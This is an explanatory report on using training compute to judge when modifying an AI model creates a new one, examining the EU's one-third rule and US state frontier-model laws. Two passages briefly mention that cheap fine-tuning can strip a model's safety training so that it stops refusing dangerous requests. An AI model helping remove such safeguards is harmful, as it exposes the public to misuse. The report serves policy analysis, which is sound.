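# Whether training compute is a good measure of how much an AI model has been changed

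## How models are modified and why the law asks whether the result is new

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train or modify an AI model. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have used it to identify models that need closer oversight. The European Commission, the executive body of the European Union, also uses it to judge when changing an existing model has in effect produced a new one. This second use matters because most organisations adapt a model that somebody else trained instead of building a large one from nothing, and the original developers keep changing their own models after release. A regulator has to decide which of these changes should bring new duties.

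### Kinds of training

A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters or weights, and training adjusts them. In pre-training, the developer starts with random weights and runs the model on trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), repeatedly adjusting the weights so that the model gets slightly better at predicting the next token. Most of a model's knowledge of language and the world comes from this stage.

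Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on a much smaller dataset, such as a few thousand legal questions with good answers. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. *Closing the gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning* (2026), an article from MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi, explains that this works well but gets expensive once a model has tens of billions of parameters.

In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts instead of copying answers it is given. A grader (a person, another model, or a program that checks whether code runs) scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers use it both to shape how a chatbot behaves in conversation and to improve its mathematics and programming. "Post-training" means any training that comes after pre-training.

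Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a way to do either fine-tuning or reinforcement learning that uses fewer computing resources. It leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. If one part of the model is a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 numbers, full fine-tuning adjusts all million of them. LoRA can instead learn two thin grids, 1,000 by 2 and 2 by 1,000, and add their product to the original, so it trains only 4,000 numbers. According to *LoRA Without Regret*, a research post from the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab, these add-ons have enough capacity for the amounts of data typical in post-training but perform worse than full fine-tuning on datasets as large as those of pre-training.

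### Counting the operations

The unit of training compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers with a decimal point. FLOP measures a total, not a speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, gives the example of a single Nvidia A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second. Over a week at that rate, the total is about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP.

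Nobody has to count operations one by one. For most language models a rule of thumb is close enough, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) adopt it:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the training compute, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The six is the approximate number of operations per weight for each token. Making the prediction takes one multiplication and one addition, and working backwards through the network to find how each weight should change takes about four more operations. A model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP. A developer can also estimate compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the running time, the peak speed and the share of that speed achieved. The European Commission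 accepts either method, with a margin of error of 30%.

With LoRA, a developer can train less than a hundredth as many numbers as in full fine-tuning but save only about a third of the compute. Of the four backward operations, roughly two carry the error signal back through the layers and two work out the corrections to the weights. LoRA still needs the first two but skips nearly all of the second two, which leaves about four operations out of six. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide for programmers, similarly puts LoRA's compute at about 67% of that of full fine-tuning.

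Now apply the formula to a modification. Fine-tune all the weights of that 8-billion-parameter model on 150 million tokens and the cost is 7.2 × 10^18 FLOP, one hundred-thousandth of the original. The parameter count cancels out, because it is the same before and after. What remains is the number of new tokens divided by the number of old ones. For ordinary full fine-tuning, then, the compute share is a measure of how much more text the model went through, and it carries no information about what the text was. (Reinforcement learning is messier, since the model also spends compute on generating its attempts.)

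### Four things that can change

Capability is what a model can do when given a task, and generality is the range of tasks it can handle competently. A model can be capable without being general. One of the European Commission's examples is a model trained with 10^24 FLOP only to transcribe speech. However well it transcribes, it is not a "general-purpose AI model", the EU AI Act's term for a model that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks.

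Propensity is what a model tends to do when it could act in several ways. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) point out in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* that more capability never hurts performance on a task, but too much or too little of a propensity can. They illustrate this with a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The 50% chance of $30 is worth the most on average, at $15. A reckless model goes for the $500 and an overcautious one takes the $10, so both do worse on average than they could, even if they can calculate which option is best.

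Risk is the likelihood and scale of harm, and much of it depends on factors outside the model. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which developers can voluntarily follow to comply with the AI Act, lists a model's capabilities and propensities as sources of large-scale risk, along with its number of users, the tools it can access and the level of human oversight.

One of the propensities that Romero-Alvarado and colleagues measured is a trivial preference for red over blue. A developer could fine-tune a model to prefer red slightly, so that it picks a red pot with $100 over a blue pot with $101 but still picks the blue pot if it holds $200. This would change the model's propensity without changing how well it counts or how many kinds of task it handles, and without endangering anyone. If the developer instead left the model as it was but offered it to fifty million people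 rather than fifty, only the risk would change.

Several often change together. The same paper describes a system that is good at assigning staff to jobs but is biased about age or gender. It can produce the best allocation when the files omit those details, so a test without them would miss the bias, but in real use the system would repeatedly treat people unfairly. The distinction also has some predictive value. The researchers pushed six families of models towards one end or the other of four propensities, and the levels estimated on one set of questions predicted behaviour on held-back tasks. Propensities and capabilities together predicted behaviour better than either alone. The propensity questions were easy, had three options and were designed to bring out the tendencies, so it is less clear how well the method would work on ordinary tasks.

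### What depends on calling a model new

The AI Act places its duties on the "provider" of a model, meaning roughly whoever develops it, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under their own name. The Act's preamble acknowledges that people may modify or fine-tune models "into new models", but the Act does not specify how much change that takes. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) traces this gap to a more basic one, that the Act does not make clear what counts as a model. A "downstream modifier", someone other than the original provider who changes a model, therefore cannot tell from the Act alone whether they have become a provider. Under the Commission's guidelines, a modifier becomes a provider if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute, though this threshold is only indicative.

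*Article 53* of the Act requires a provider to keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties in most cases. A modifier who becomes a provider takes on these duties too, but according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the paperwork need only cover the changes and the new training data.

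The Act's testing duties apply to models with "systemic risk", its term for large-scale risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models. Providers of these models must notify the Commission, evaluate the model (including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave), assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. A modifier who becomes the provider of such a model takes on all these duties, but one who does not count as a provider has none of them, however differently the model now behaves.

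Liability for harm falls under a separate law, the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) on defective products, which treats software as a product and covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. Anyone who "substantially modifies" a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it, counts as a manufacturer and can owe compensation to people the product injures. Where product-safety rules set no threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or raises the level of risk. This definition does not mention compute, and the Commission's guidelines expressly do not extend to liability. A company whose fine-tuning leaves it outside the AI Act's provider duties could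 therefore still count as a manufacturer under the directive. The modifier has a defence if the defect lies in a part of the product that the modification did not affect, but it is easier to see how this would apply to a car with new brakes than to a network in which fine-tuning has changed every weight.

### Why regulators settled on compute

Two early rules used training compute thresholds as a proxy for what a model can do. A US executive order of October 2023, since revoked, required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The AI Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) explains that governments often learn a model's capabilities only after training or even after release.

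Compute is available earlier, because a developer planning a training run worth millions of dollars has to estimate it in advance anyway, as Heim and Koessler point out in their 2024 paper, the fullest defence of the idea from that period. Reporting the figure costs almost nothing, and cloud companies can check it without seeing the model's design. A high threshold also exempts small firms and universities, because they are unlikely to spend that much on compute (by Heim and Koessler's estimate, about $7 million for 10^25 operations and $70 million for 10^26).

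Compute is useful for this purpose only if it is related to risk, and Heim and Koessler connect the two in three steps. Studies of scaling laws found that models trained with more compute make smaller prediction errors. Models with smaller errors tend to be more capable, and more capable models tend to pose greater risk, partly because people use them more widely. Each of these relationships is loose, and Heim and Koessler themselves call compute "a very crude proxy". They therefore conclude that a compute threshold should serve as a first filter, and that closer tests of the model should determine which safeguards it needs.

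The best-known criticism of thresholds came in the same year from Sara Hooker, then head of the research group Cohere For AI, in the essay *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a summary for policymakers from Cohere, the model developer Hooker worked for, argues that compute is an unreliable measure of both capability and risk. According to the summary, better data, architectures and post-training can all raise capability without a matching rise in compute. For example, Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, outperformed Falcon 180B, with 180 billion. The summary also argues that risk depends on the training data, the safety work and the setting in which people use the model.

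That comparison between small and large models is compatible with compute being a decent guide, because size is only one of the two factors in the formula. One of the European Commission's worked examples is a model with 600 million parameters that took more compute to train than one with 3.8 billion, because its developer used about eleven times as much text.

The point about improving methods is harder to answer. If each year's techniques reach a given level of capability with fewer operations, a fixed number of FLOP stands for a different level of capability every year. Hooker called fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds newer ways that capability can grow without a matching increase in training compute. Letting a model work longer on each question can make it more capable with no further training, and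 distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a large one, can produce comparable abilities with much less compute. Heim and Koessler expected the correlation between compute and capability to weaken gradually, leaving time to adjust. *Article 51* of the AI Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when algorithmic improvements make it necessary, and the Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* page lists the 10^25 figure as under review. *Beyond Training* (2026) still supports using thresholds to screen models at the training stage, but not to govern what happens to them afterwards.

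Modifications happen after pre-training, and even the defenders of compute were wary of measuring it there. Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count pre-training compute alone. Fine-tuning, they wrote, usually took about 1% as much compute as pre-training, and 14% in the largest case they knew of, apart from a small robotics model at about 200%. Developers also fine-tune so often that measuring every round would be a burden. And because the scaling laws relate performance to pre-training compute, they saw no empirical basis for adding the rest. Yet the same paper cites estimates that post-training can improve a model as much as a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training compute would. If so, a stage that adds 1% to the compute can improve a model as much as a much larger pre-training run. Developers' gains now come increasingly from post-training, according to heise online's *AI Safety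 Report 2026*, a news article on that year's International AI Safety Report.

The evidence for compute comes from comparing models trained from scratch with different numbers of operations. A rule for modifiers applies the same unit to a single model before and after a change. Does a measure that ranks models trained from scratch also measure how much one model has changed?

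## The European Commission's one-third rule

In its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission uses training compute to indicate when a model has changed so much that whoever modified it should take on a provider's duties, but it does not make compute the legal test. The guidelines are not binding, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. They still matter in practice because the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that on 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

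### The test and its indicator

Paragraphs 60 to 71 of the guidelines cover anyone who modifies a general-purpose model, other than its original provider or someone acting on that provider's behalf. The Commission starts from its *Blue Guide*, a handbook on EU product rules. Under the handbook, a product may count as new after important changes meant to alter its original performance, purpose or type. The Commission infers that only some modifications of a model should make the modifier a provider.

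Under paragraph 62, a modifier becomes a provider only if there is a "significant change" in the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. A significant change in any one of these is enough. Paragraph 63 gives an "indicative criterion" for such a change, which is that the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

The list omits propensity, which is what a model tends to do. A change in propensity counts only if it also affects systemic risk, or is large enough to show up as a change in capability or generality. If a company fine-tunes a small model so that it favours male applicants when ranking CVs, and the model remains as capable as before, the change does not clearly fit any of the three headings.

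Because the criterion is only indicative, a modifier who uses more than a third of the original compute could argue that the model has hardly changed, and one who uses less could still be a provider. The Commission adds that a case-by-case assessment will always be necessary. Its FAQ states the rule more firmly, saying that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" they use more than a third of the original compute. Read literally, this means that a modifier who uses a third or less never becomes a provider, however much the model changes. This is hard to reconcile with the FAQ's own statement that each case needs its own assessment.

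The guidelines themselves contain a similar slip. A footnote on models with systemic risk lists the one-third threshold as one of only two things that trigger the duty to notify the Commission. But paragraph 71 requires notification from any modifier who becomes the provider of such a model, and under paragraph 62 a modifier could become one with far less compute.

Lawyers' summaries mostly follow the guidelines rather than the FAQ. CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, a law firm's overview, treats significant change as the core test and the one-third threshold as a rule of thumb. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) says the Commission generally presumes a significant change above one-third and otherwise decides case by case. But the simpler version also appears in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed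 a general purpose AI model or not*, a news report, which says modifiers come under the rules only if they exceed one-third.

### What a third amounts to

The earlier example model, with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, took 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP to train, so the one-third threshold is 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP. Full fine-tuning uses 6 × 8 × 10^9 = 4.8 × 10^10 FLOP per token, so the modifier would reach the threshold after 5 trillion tokens. LoRA uses about four operations per weight instead of six, so it would take about 7.5 trillion tokens.

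If a company fine-tunes the model on 100 million tokens, or roughly 75 million English words, it uses 4.8 × 10^18 FLOP, about 7 millionths of the original compute. The company would have to do this 50,000 times to reach the one-third threshold.

The Commission accepts in paragraph 67 that few modifications may currently meet the criterion. At least one later model, Composer 2 from the coding company Cursor, appears to have met it.

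### The Commission's reasons

The rule can be justified even if compute is an imprecise measure of change. Thousands of companies adapt models, and each needs to know, preferably before it starts, whether it will have a provider's duties. In spring 2025 the EU AI Office, which supervises AI for the Commission, invited comments on a draft titled *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*. In it, the office judged benchmarks still too immature to classify models reliably, and called compute an imperfect proxy but the best available one for legal certainty. Both remarks were about deciding which models are general-purpose, but they apply at least as well to modifications, which are often made by much smaller companies.

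The Commission set the threshold mainly because it expects a model modified with this much compute to change significantly. This is plausible, since using a third of the original training compute makes the modification comparable in scale to the original training, and few people would pay for that without expecting a substantial result.

A modification of this size will also have used a lot of data, which matters for the copyright policy and the public summary of training content. Compute suits this purpose better than any other it serves in the guidelines. In full fine-tuning, the compute share is the ratio of new text to old, so a modifier above one third has trained on a body of text that the original provider's summary does not describe. Compute is a weaker guide to the amount of new text if the modifier trains on the same text many times or uses reinforcement learning, where the model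 writes much of its own training text.

For models with systemic risk, the Commission also argues that the original provider, which has to assess and reduce its model's risks, cannot reasonably foresee how a modification on this scale will affect them. The duty should therefore pass to the modifier, who can find out. This argument depends on who can know a change's effects, and only indirectly on how large the change is. It also suggests a defence of leaving out modifications that use little compute. A developer can foresee that somebody will fine-tune its model on a few thousand examples to stop it refusing dangerous requests, and can try this itself before release. But foreseeing the modification does not prevent it, especially once anyone can download the weights.

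The threshold is relative so that it treats modifiers of small and large models equally. If it were 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for every model, a modifier of the 8-billion-parameter model could train on about 700 billion tokens before crossing it. A modifier of an 80-billion-parameter model could train on only 70 billion, because each token takes ten times as much compute. A threshold relative to the original compute removes this difference because the number of parameters cancels out.

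The one-third threshold still depends on how much data the original model was trained on. The Commission's annex includes a model with 2.5 billion parameters trained on 12 trillion tokens and one with 1.7 billion parameters trained on 36 trillion. A developer modifying the first would reach the threshold after training it on another 4 trillion tokens, compared with 12 trillion for the second. Perhaps a model trained on three times as much text also needs three times as much new text to change it, but the Commission does not argue this.

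The Commission presents the rule as forward-looking. It expects modifications to use more compute over time, which would make more modifiers into providers, and it says its approach may change as the technology and the market change. On this view, the rule is working as intended even if it applies to almost nobody in its first year.

None of these reasons explains why the threshold is one third rather than some other fraction. The Commission cites no experiment or dataset in which a model changed significantly at that point, and the history of the number does not suggest that there was one. In the draft, the AI Office proposed a third of a fixed quantity, 10^22 FLOP, which was then its proposed threshold for calling a model general-purpose. For the 8-billion-parameter model, that is about 70 billion tokens, compared with 5 trillion under the final rule. The AI Office expected a significant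 change at the lower figure, and the Commission gave nearly the same justification for a figure about 70 times higher. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two texts, lists the threshold as unchanged, although the quantity it is a third of had changed.

### When the original compute is unknown

Many developers do not publish how much compute they used. If a modifier cannot be expected to know the figure and cannot estimate it, paragraph 64 substitutes a fixed threshold. For a model with systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24. For any other general-purpose model, it is a third of 10^23, or about 3.3 × 10^22.

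| Original training compute (FLOP) | Threshold if the modifier knows it | Threshold if the modifier does not | How many times lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.2 × 10^23 (the 8-billion-parameter example) | 2.4 × 10^23 | 3.3 × 10^22 | 7 |
| 9 × 10^24 (just below the systemic-risk line) | 3 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^22 | 90 |
| 10^26 (with systemic risk) | 3.3 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 10 |

For the 8-billion-parameter model, not knowing the original training compute lowers the threshold from 5 trillion tokens to about 700 billion. Each substitute is a third of the least compute that a model in its class would normally have used, so a modifier who stays below the substitute will almost always be below the true third as well. But the substitutes also flag many modifiers who are below the true third, because someone else kept the original figure secret.

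The jump between the two substitutes is odder. Say two developers disclose nothing about their models, one trained with slightly less than 10^25 FLOP and classed as an ordinary general-purpose model, the other trained with slightly more and classed as having systemic risk. A company that uses 10^24 FLOP to modify the first model uses 30 times its threshold, but the same amount is less than a third of the threshold for the second, riskier model. If the true training figures were known, the company would be below the threshold in both cases.

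### Which operations count

The rule compares two amounts of training compute, so its result depends on what counts as training compute. Paragraph 63 refers the reader to paragraph 115 for the definition, but because of a numbering error, the definition is actually in paragraph 118. For a model without systemic risk, training compute is the total compute that directly contributes to updating the parameters. For a model with systemic risk, or to find out whether a model has it, the provider must count cumulative compute, which as a general rule means all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities.

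Cumulative compute includes the compute used to generate synthetic training data, unless that data is publicly accessible. This applies even to data the developer discards. In the Commission's example, a developer who generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 has to count the compute used to generate all 100. The developer may leave out compute used for evaluations, failed experiments, training a larger model whose outputs a smaller one learns from, and training reward models, which score a model's outputs in reinforcement learning.

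The Commission does not mention the attempts themselves. They closely resemble synthetic data, so a developer should probably count them for a model with systemic risk. For other models, it is unclear whether writing an attempt "directly" contributes to a parameter update, particularly if the developer discards the attempt.

Counting the compute used to generate training data can determine whether a modification crosses the one-third threshold. Generating a token takes about two operations per weight, and training on one takes about six. Suppose a company has its model write 100 answers of equal length to each problem and trains on the best 10. For every 10 tokens it trains on, the model generates 100. Training then takes 60 operations per weight and generation takes 200, for a total of 260. If the training alone used 10% of the original model's training compute, the whole modification used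 about 43%, so the company crosses the threshold only if generation counts.

Compute estimates are also subject to measurement error. The draft presumed approximations to be valid if they changed the result by less than 5%, while the final text accepts estimates within 30%. If that margin applies to both the original and the modification, a reported share of one third could be a true share of anywhere from about 18% to 62%. This makes no difference for most modifiers, because a share of 7 millionths is far below a third however it is counted. It matters for the few companies whose modifications are large enough that the rule might apply.

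### Several modifications in a row

Fine-tuned models are often fine-tuned again, but the guidelines contain no rule for adding modifications together. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) considers a single company that passes the one-third threshold in several steps. Orrick notes that the AI Act stresses a model's whole life cycle and counts compute cumulatively, and advises companies to keep a running total.

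A running total does not help when different companies make the modifications. Suppose company B modifies company A's model using 30% of the original compute, and company C then uses the same amount to modify B's version. Together they have used 60%, but neither has passed a third. The Commission also does not settle which model is the "original" for C. If it is B's version, C's threshold rises to a third of 130%, or about 43% of the compute A used, and each further modification would raise it again. If B's version never became a new model, it seems more natural to measure from A's.

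Under the draft, if a modification took a model's total compute past 10^25 FLOP, the AI Office would have presumed the modifier to be the provider of a model with systemic risk, however small the modification. This was because nobody would have assessed the systemic risk of the original model, which was below that threshold. The section on modifiers in the final version omits this rule. A company can now take a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, add 1.8 × 10^24, and reach a total of 1.08 × 10^25. It has used only a fifth of the original compute, so the indicative criterion does not make it a provider, and the original provider never had to assess a model of that size. The Commission could still rely on the general test of significant change.

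### Why the original developer is exempt

In the draft, the AI Office applied fixed compute thresholds to the original provider as well. If a developer continued to train its own model, the result would have counted as a "distinct model" after about 3 × 10^21 FLOP of modification, or after about 3 × 10^24 FLOP for the systemic-risk duties. Below those thresholds, it would have counted as a version of the same model.

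The Commission dropped this. In the final text, a model's lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run and includes everything the provider later does to the model, before or after release. Only another large pre-training run produces a new model. A developer can therefore use 10^25 FLOP on pre-training and as much again on reinforcement learning and still have one model. But an outside company that uses 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train the same weights further would meet the criterion for becoming the provider of a modified model.

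This makes no sense as a way of measuring change, because the effect of a training run on the weights does not depend on who pays for it, but it is easier to defend as a way of allocating responsibility. The original provider already has the duties and keeps them when it changes the model. It must keep its documentation up to date throughout the model's lifecycle and, if the model has systemic risk, continuously assess and reduce the risks. An outsider has no such duties until a rule imposes them. The Commission also points out that developers constantly merge, compress and distil their own models, which makes it difficult to say where one model ends and the next begins.

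The exemption still matters in practice, because providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply with the Act, and the Commission applies this deadline to the model's entire lifecycle. A developer can therefore keep improving an older model under the later deadline. Endal, Vcric and colleagues (2025), a group of compliance professionals, write in *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* that it is unclear what the Commission expects of somebody who substantially modifies such a model while the original provider may not yet have to comply.

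It can also be difficult to decide who modified a model. Some developers let customers fine-tune a model through an online interface but don't share the weights. The Commission would decide case by case whether the customer or the developer is the modifier, and control over the weights may be an important factor. The same training on the same data could then count as the customer's modification if the customer downloaded the weights, but as part of the original model's lifecycle if the customer used the interface.

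### Objections and replies

Most of the criticism concerns modifications that use far less compute than the one-third threshold. Endal and colleagues write that a modification may need little compute and still significantly affect a model and its risks. They add that critics made this point during the consultation and that the AI Office acknowledged it. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* likewise argues that light fine-tuning can remove a model's safety guardrails, while much more extensive training may change its function less. On the removal of guardrails, it cites a 2024 paper by Dmitrii Volkov about stripping the safety training from Meta's open-weight model Llama 3 in minutes.

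The criterion is only indicative, and paragraph 62 covers modifications that use little compute but have a large effect. But the Commission gives modifiers no other indicator, no list of tests and no worked example of a significant change below the one-third threshold, so a company that wants to apply paragraph 62 has to invent its own method. The AI Office gave this problem little weight in April 2025, when its draft assumed that no downstream modification had yet significantly changed systemic risk. The Commission left that assumption out of the final text but kept the high threshold. The JRC, the Commission's own research centre, has since studied how to measure changes in behaviour directly, and the scholars Philipp Hacker and Matthias Holweg have proposed a legal test that takes account of risk.

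The opposite worry is that the Act would apply to too many people. Its preamble limits a modifier's duties to the modification, and MLex's *How the EU's rules on AI models will ripple down*, a news analysis, took this to mean that anyone who alters a model has duties in proportion to the change. Even some businesses that never change a model's weights were unsure whether they had duties. Endal and colleagues describe an IT company that sold chatbots built on OpenAI's GPT-4, with its own prompts and access to customers' documents, and did not know whether selling them under its own brand made it a model provider. It concluded that it was not one, but decided to keep technical documentation anyway. The one-third rule addresses this worry well, because nearly every company that adapts a model can show with a rough calculation that it is below the threshold. Even above the threshold, the duties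 for an ordinary general-purpose model are modest.

Orrick is more concerned about who is responsible for a modification below the one-third threshold. The guidelines do not settle this. Orrick infers that the original provider remains responsible, even for changes it did not make, unless the modifier puts the model on the market under its own name. (That exception is hard to reconcile with paragraph 62, since many people release lightly fine-tuned models under new names.) But the Act does not require the modifier to tell the original provider anything. New training data can give a model different biases and risks, so the documentation could go out of date with nobody able to correct it.

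Orrick's remedy is a contract in which the provider requires its customers to report modifications, submit to audits, limit what they change and cover any resulting fines. This may work for a model that a company licenses to known customers. It works much less well for open-source models, because the provider loses its exemption from some of the Act's duties if the licence restricts the right to modify the model. The Commission allows proportionate restrictions on dangerous uses, but a duty to report every fine-tune would go much further.

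Koen Holtman and Ze Shen Chin of the AI Standards Lab, a research group, argue that a more basic problem is that the Commission never clearly defines an AI model. In their analysis, published in the same month as the guidelines and summarised in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, they say this leaves doubt about whether some modified models escape regulation altogether. For example, adding a LoRA add-on leaves every original weight unchanged, so whether it modifies the model or attaches a new component to it depends on what counts as part of the model. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, which Chin co-wrote, counts the add-on as part of the model because it consists of trained parameters.

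Two months earlier, Chin and Holtman had proposed a practical solution in a white paper. They suggested that the provider of a new model state in advance, in its documentation, exactly what it considers the model to include. Modifiers would then at least know what they were modifying. The risk is that providers would draw the boundary wherever it suited them. Even with a clear boundary, it would still be uncertain how much change inside it is significant, as *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* acknowledges about its own definitions.

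### What happens above the line

A company that exceeds the one-third threshold when modifying an ordinary general-purpose model mainly has to document the modification. If it is based outside the EU, it must also appoint a representative inside it.

If the original model has systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model does too, and the modifier takes on all the extra duties that apply to such models. The modifier must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will, and report its compute to two significant figures. It can contest the presumption with evidence such as benchmark results, for instance if it has turned a frontier model into a narrow and weaker one. It cannot rebut the presumption with its safety measures, because the Commission considers those ways to manage a risk rather than proof that there is none.

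### Whether the text has changed

The Commission has promised to review its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) when experience or technology makes it necessary, and may amend or withdraw them. There is no good evidence that it has done so yet. In May 2026 the guidelines' official web page still gave 18 July 2025 as the publication date and listed no revision.

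A client note by the law firm Mayer Brown, dated 30 July 2026, mentions guidelines on the scope of the general-purpose rules published on 18 July 2026. The year is probably a misprint for 2025, since guidelines on the same subject came out on 18 July 2025, and 18 July 2026 was a Saturday. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a think-tank paper from June, explains that the Commission is also working on separate guidelines that cover "substantial modification". Those concern high-risk AI systems, such as software for screening job applicants, and will not replace the one-third rule for models.

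## How American state laws treat modified models

California, New York and Illinois each have a law on "frontier models", the most capable general-purpose models, and all three identify them by training compute. The laws add the compute used to modify a model to the compute used to train the original, then compare the sum with a fixed threshold of 10^26 operations. The Commission's one-third rule instead divides the modification's compute by the original model's. If a model is already above the state threshold, its developer must report again after a "substantial" modification, but the laws largely leave developers to decide what counts as substantial.

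### SB 1047 and its derivatives

An earlier bill, California's *SB 1047* (2024), had a separate threshold for modifications. The legislature passed it in August, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the next month. It would have placed safety duties on the developer of a "covered model", one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, would have created another covered model and become a developer with the same duties.

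A model modified below that threshold was a "covered model derivative", a category that also included unmodified copies and copies combined with other software. A person who made a derivative did not become a developer, so the duties stayed with the company that had trained the original. Before training began, that company needed a procedure for testing whether derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. Under the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), as reproduced in AGORA, an archive of AI legislation, the company also had to take reasonable care to prevent derivatives from causing such harm. It could not release the model if there was an unreasonable risk that a derivative would do so.

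This was a heavy responsibility for companies that publish their weights, since they cannot control what others do with them. The bill softened it slightly by requiring developers to be able to shut down only the derivatives they controlled, and by counting harm only if the developer's own creation, storage, use or release of a model had caused or materially enabled it. But unlike the Commission's guidelines, the bill settled who was responsible for a small modification.

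The drafting was less careful about cheap fine-tuning. Read literally, the definition counted a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. At Heim and Koessler's estimate of $70 million for 10^26 operations, $10 million buys about 1.4 × 10^25 operations, so only fine-tuning between that figure and 3 × 10^25 would have qualified. A copy fine-tuned for $1,000 was neither a covered model nor, on this reading, a derivative. The legislature probably did not intend this, since it makes little sense to include unaltered copies but exclude slightly altered ones.

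The threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations was 30% of the compute of the smallest possible covered model, close to the European threshold of one third. But it was a fixed amount, so it would have been only 3% of the compute of a model trained with 10^27 operations.

The May 2024 draft relied less on counting operations. According to Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, it also covered models trained with enough compute that they could be expected to match, on common benchmarks, a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. The legislature dropped this provision before the final vote. In his veto message, which Pistillo and Villalobos quote, Newsom said a key question was whether to regulate based on cost and computations or to "evaluate the system's actual risks regardless of these factors".

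### Adding instead of dividing

A year later Newsom signed California's *SB 53* (2025), which has no category for derivatives. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting both the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" by the developer. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, also reads this as cumulative compute in its explainer *California’s SB 53*.

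New York and Illinois use the same formula almost word for word. New York's version is in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the current wording on 27 March 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's version is in SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which takes effect the same day, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

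Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and later uses another 1.5 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning. The total is 1.05 × 10^26, which makes it a frontier model in all three states. The modification used one sixth of the original compute, which is half of what the Commission's criterion requires. SB 1047 apparently would not have covered the model. As Pistillo and Villalobos read the bill, it counted fine-tuning only if the starting model was already above 10^26.

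Other combinations separate the two methods further:

| Original compute | Added compute | Added as a share of original | Total | Frontier model under the state laws? | More than a third? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 10^25 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 17% | 1.05 × 10^26 | Becomes one | No |
| 9.99 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^23 | 0.2% | 1.001 × 10^26 | Becomes one | No |
| 4 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^25 | 125% | 9 × 10^25 | No | Yes |
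| 3 × 10^26 | 1.5 × 10^26 | 50% | 4.5 × 10^26 | Already was one | Yes |

A developer takes on new duties by adding 0.2% to the training compute of a model just below the threshold, but not by more than doubling the compute of a smaller model that stays below it. This is reasonable if the aim is to find the most capable models, since a model's total training is then what matters. But crossing 10^26 is therefore no evidence that the latest modification changed the model much. Frontier status also doesn't distinguish slight later modifications from drastic ones, because the total can only go up and the model keeps its status either way.

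A ratio does at least measure the size of the modification, though only in operations.

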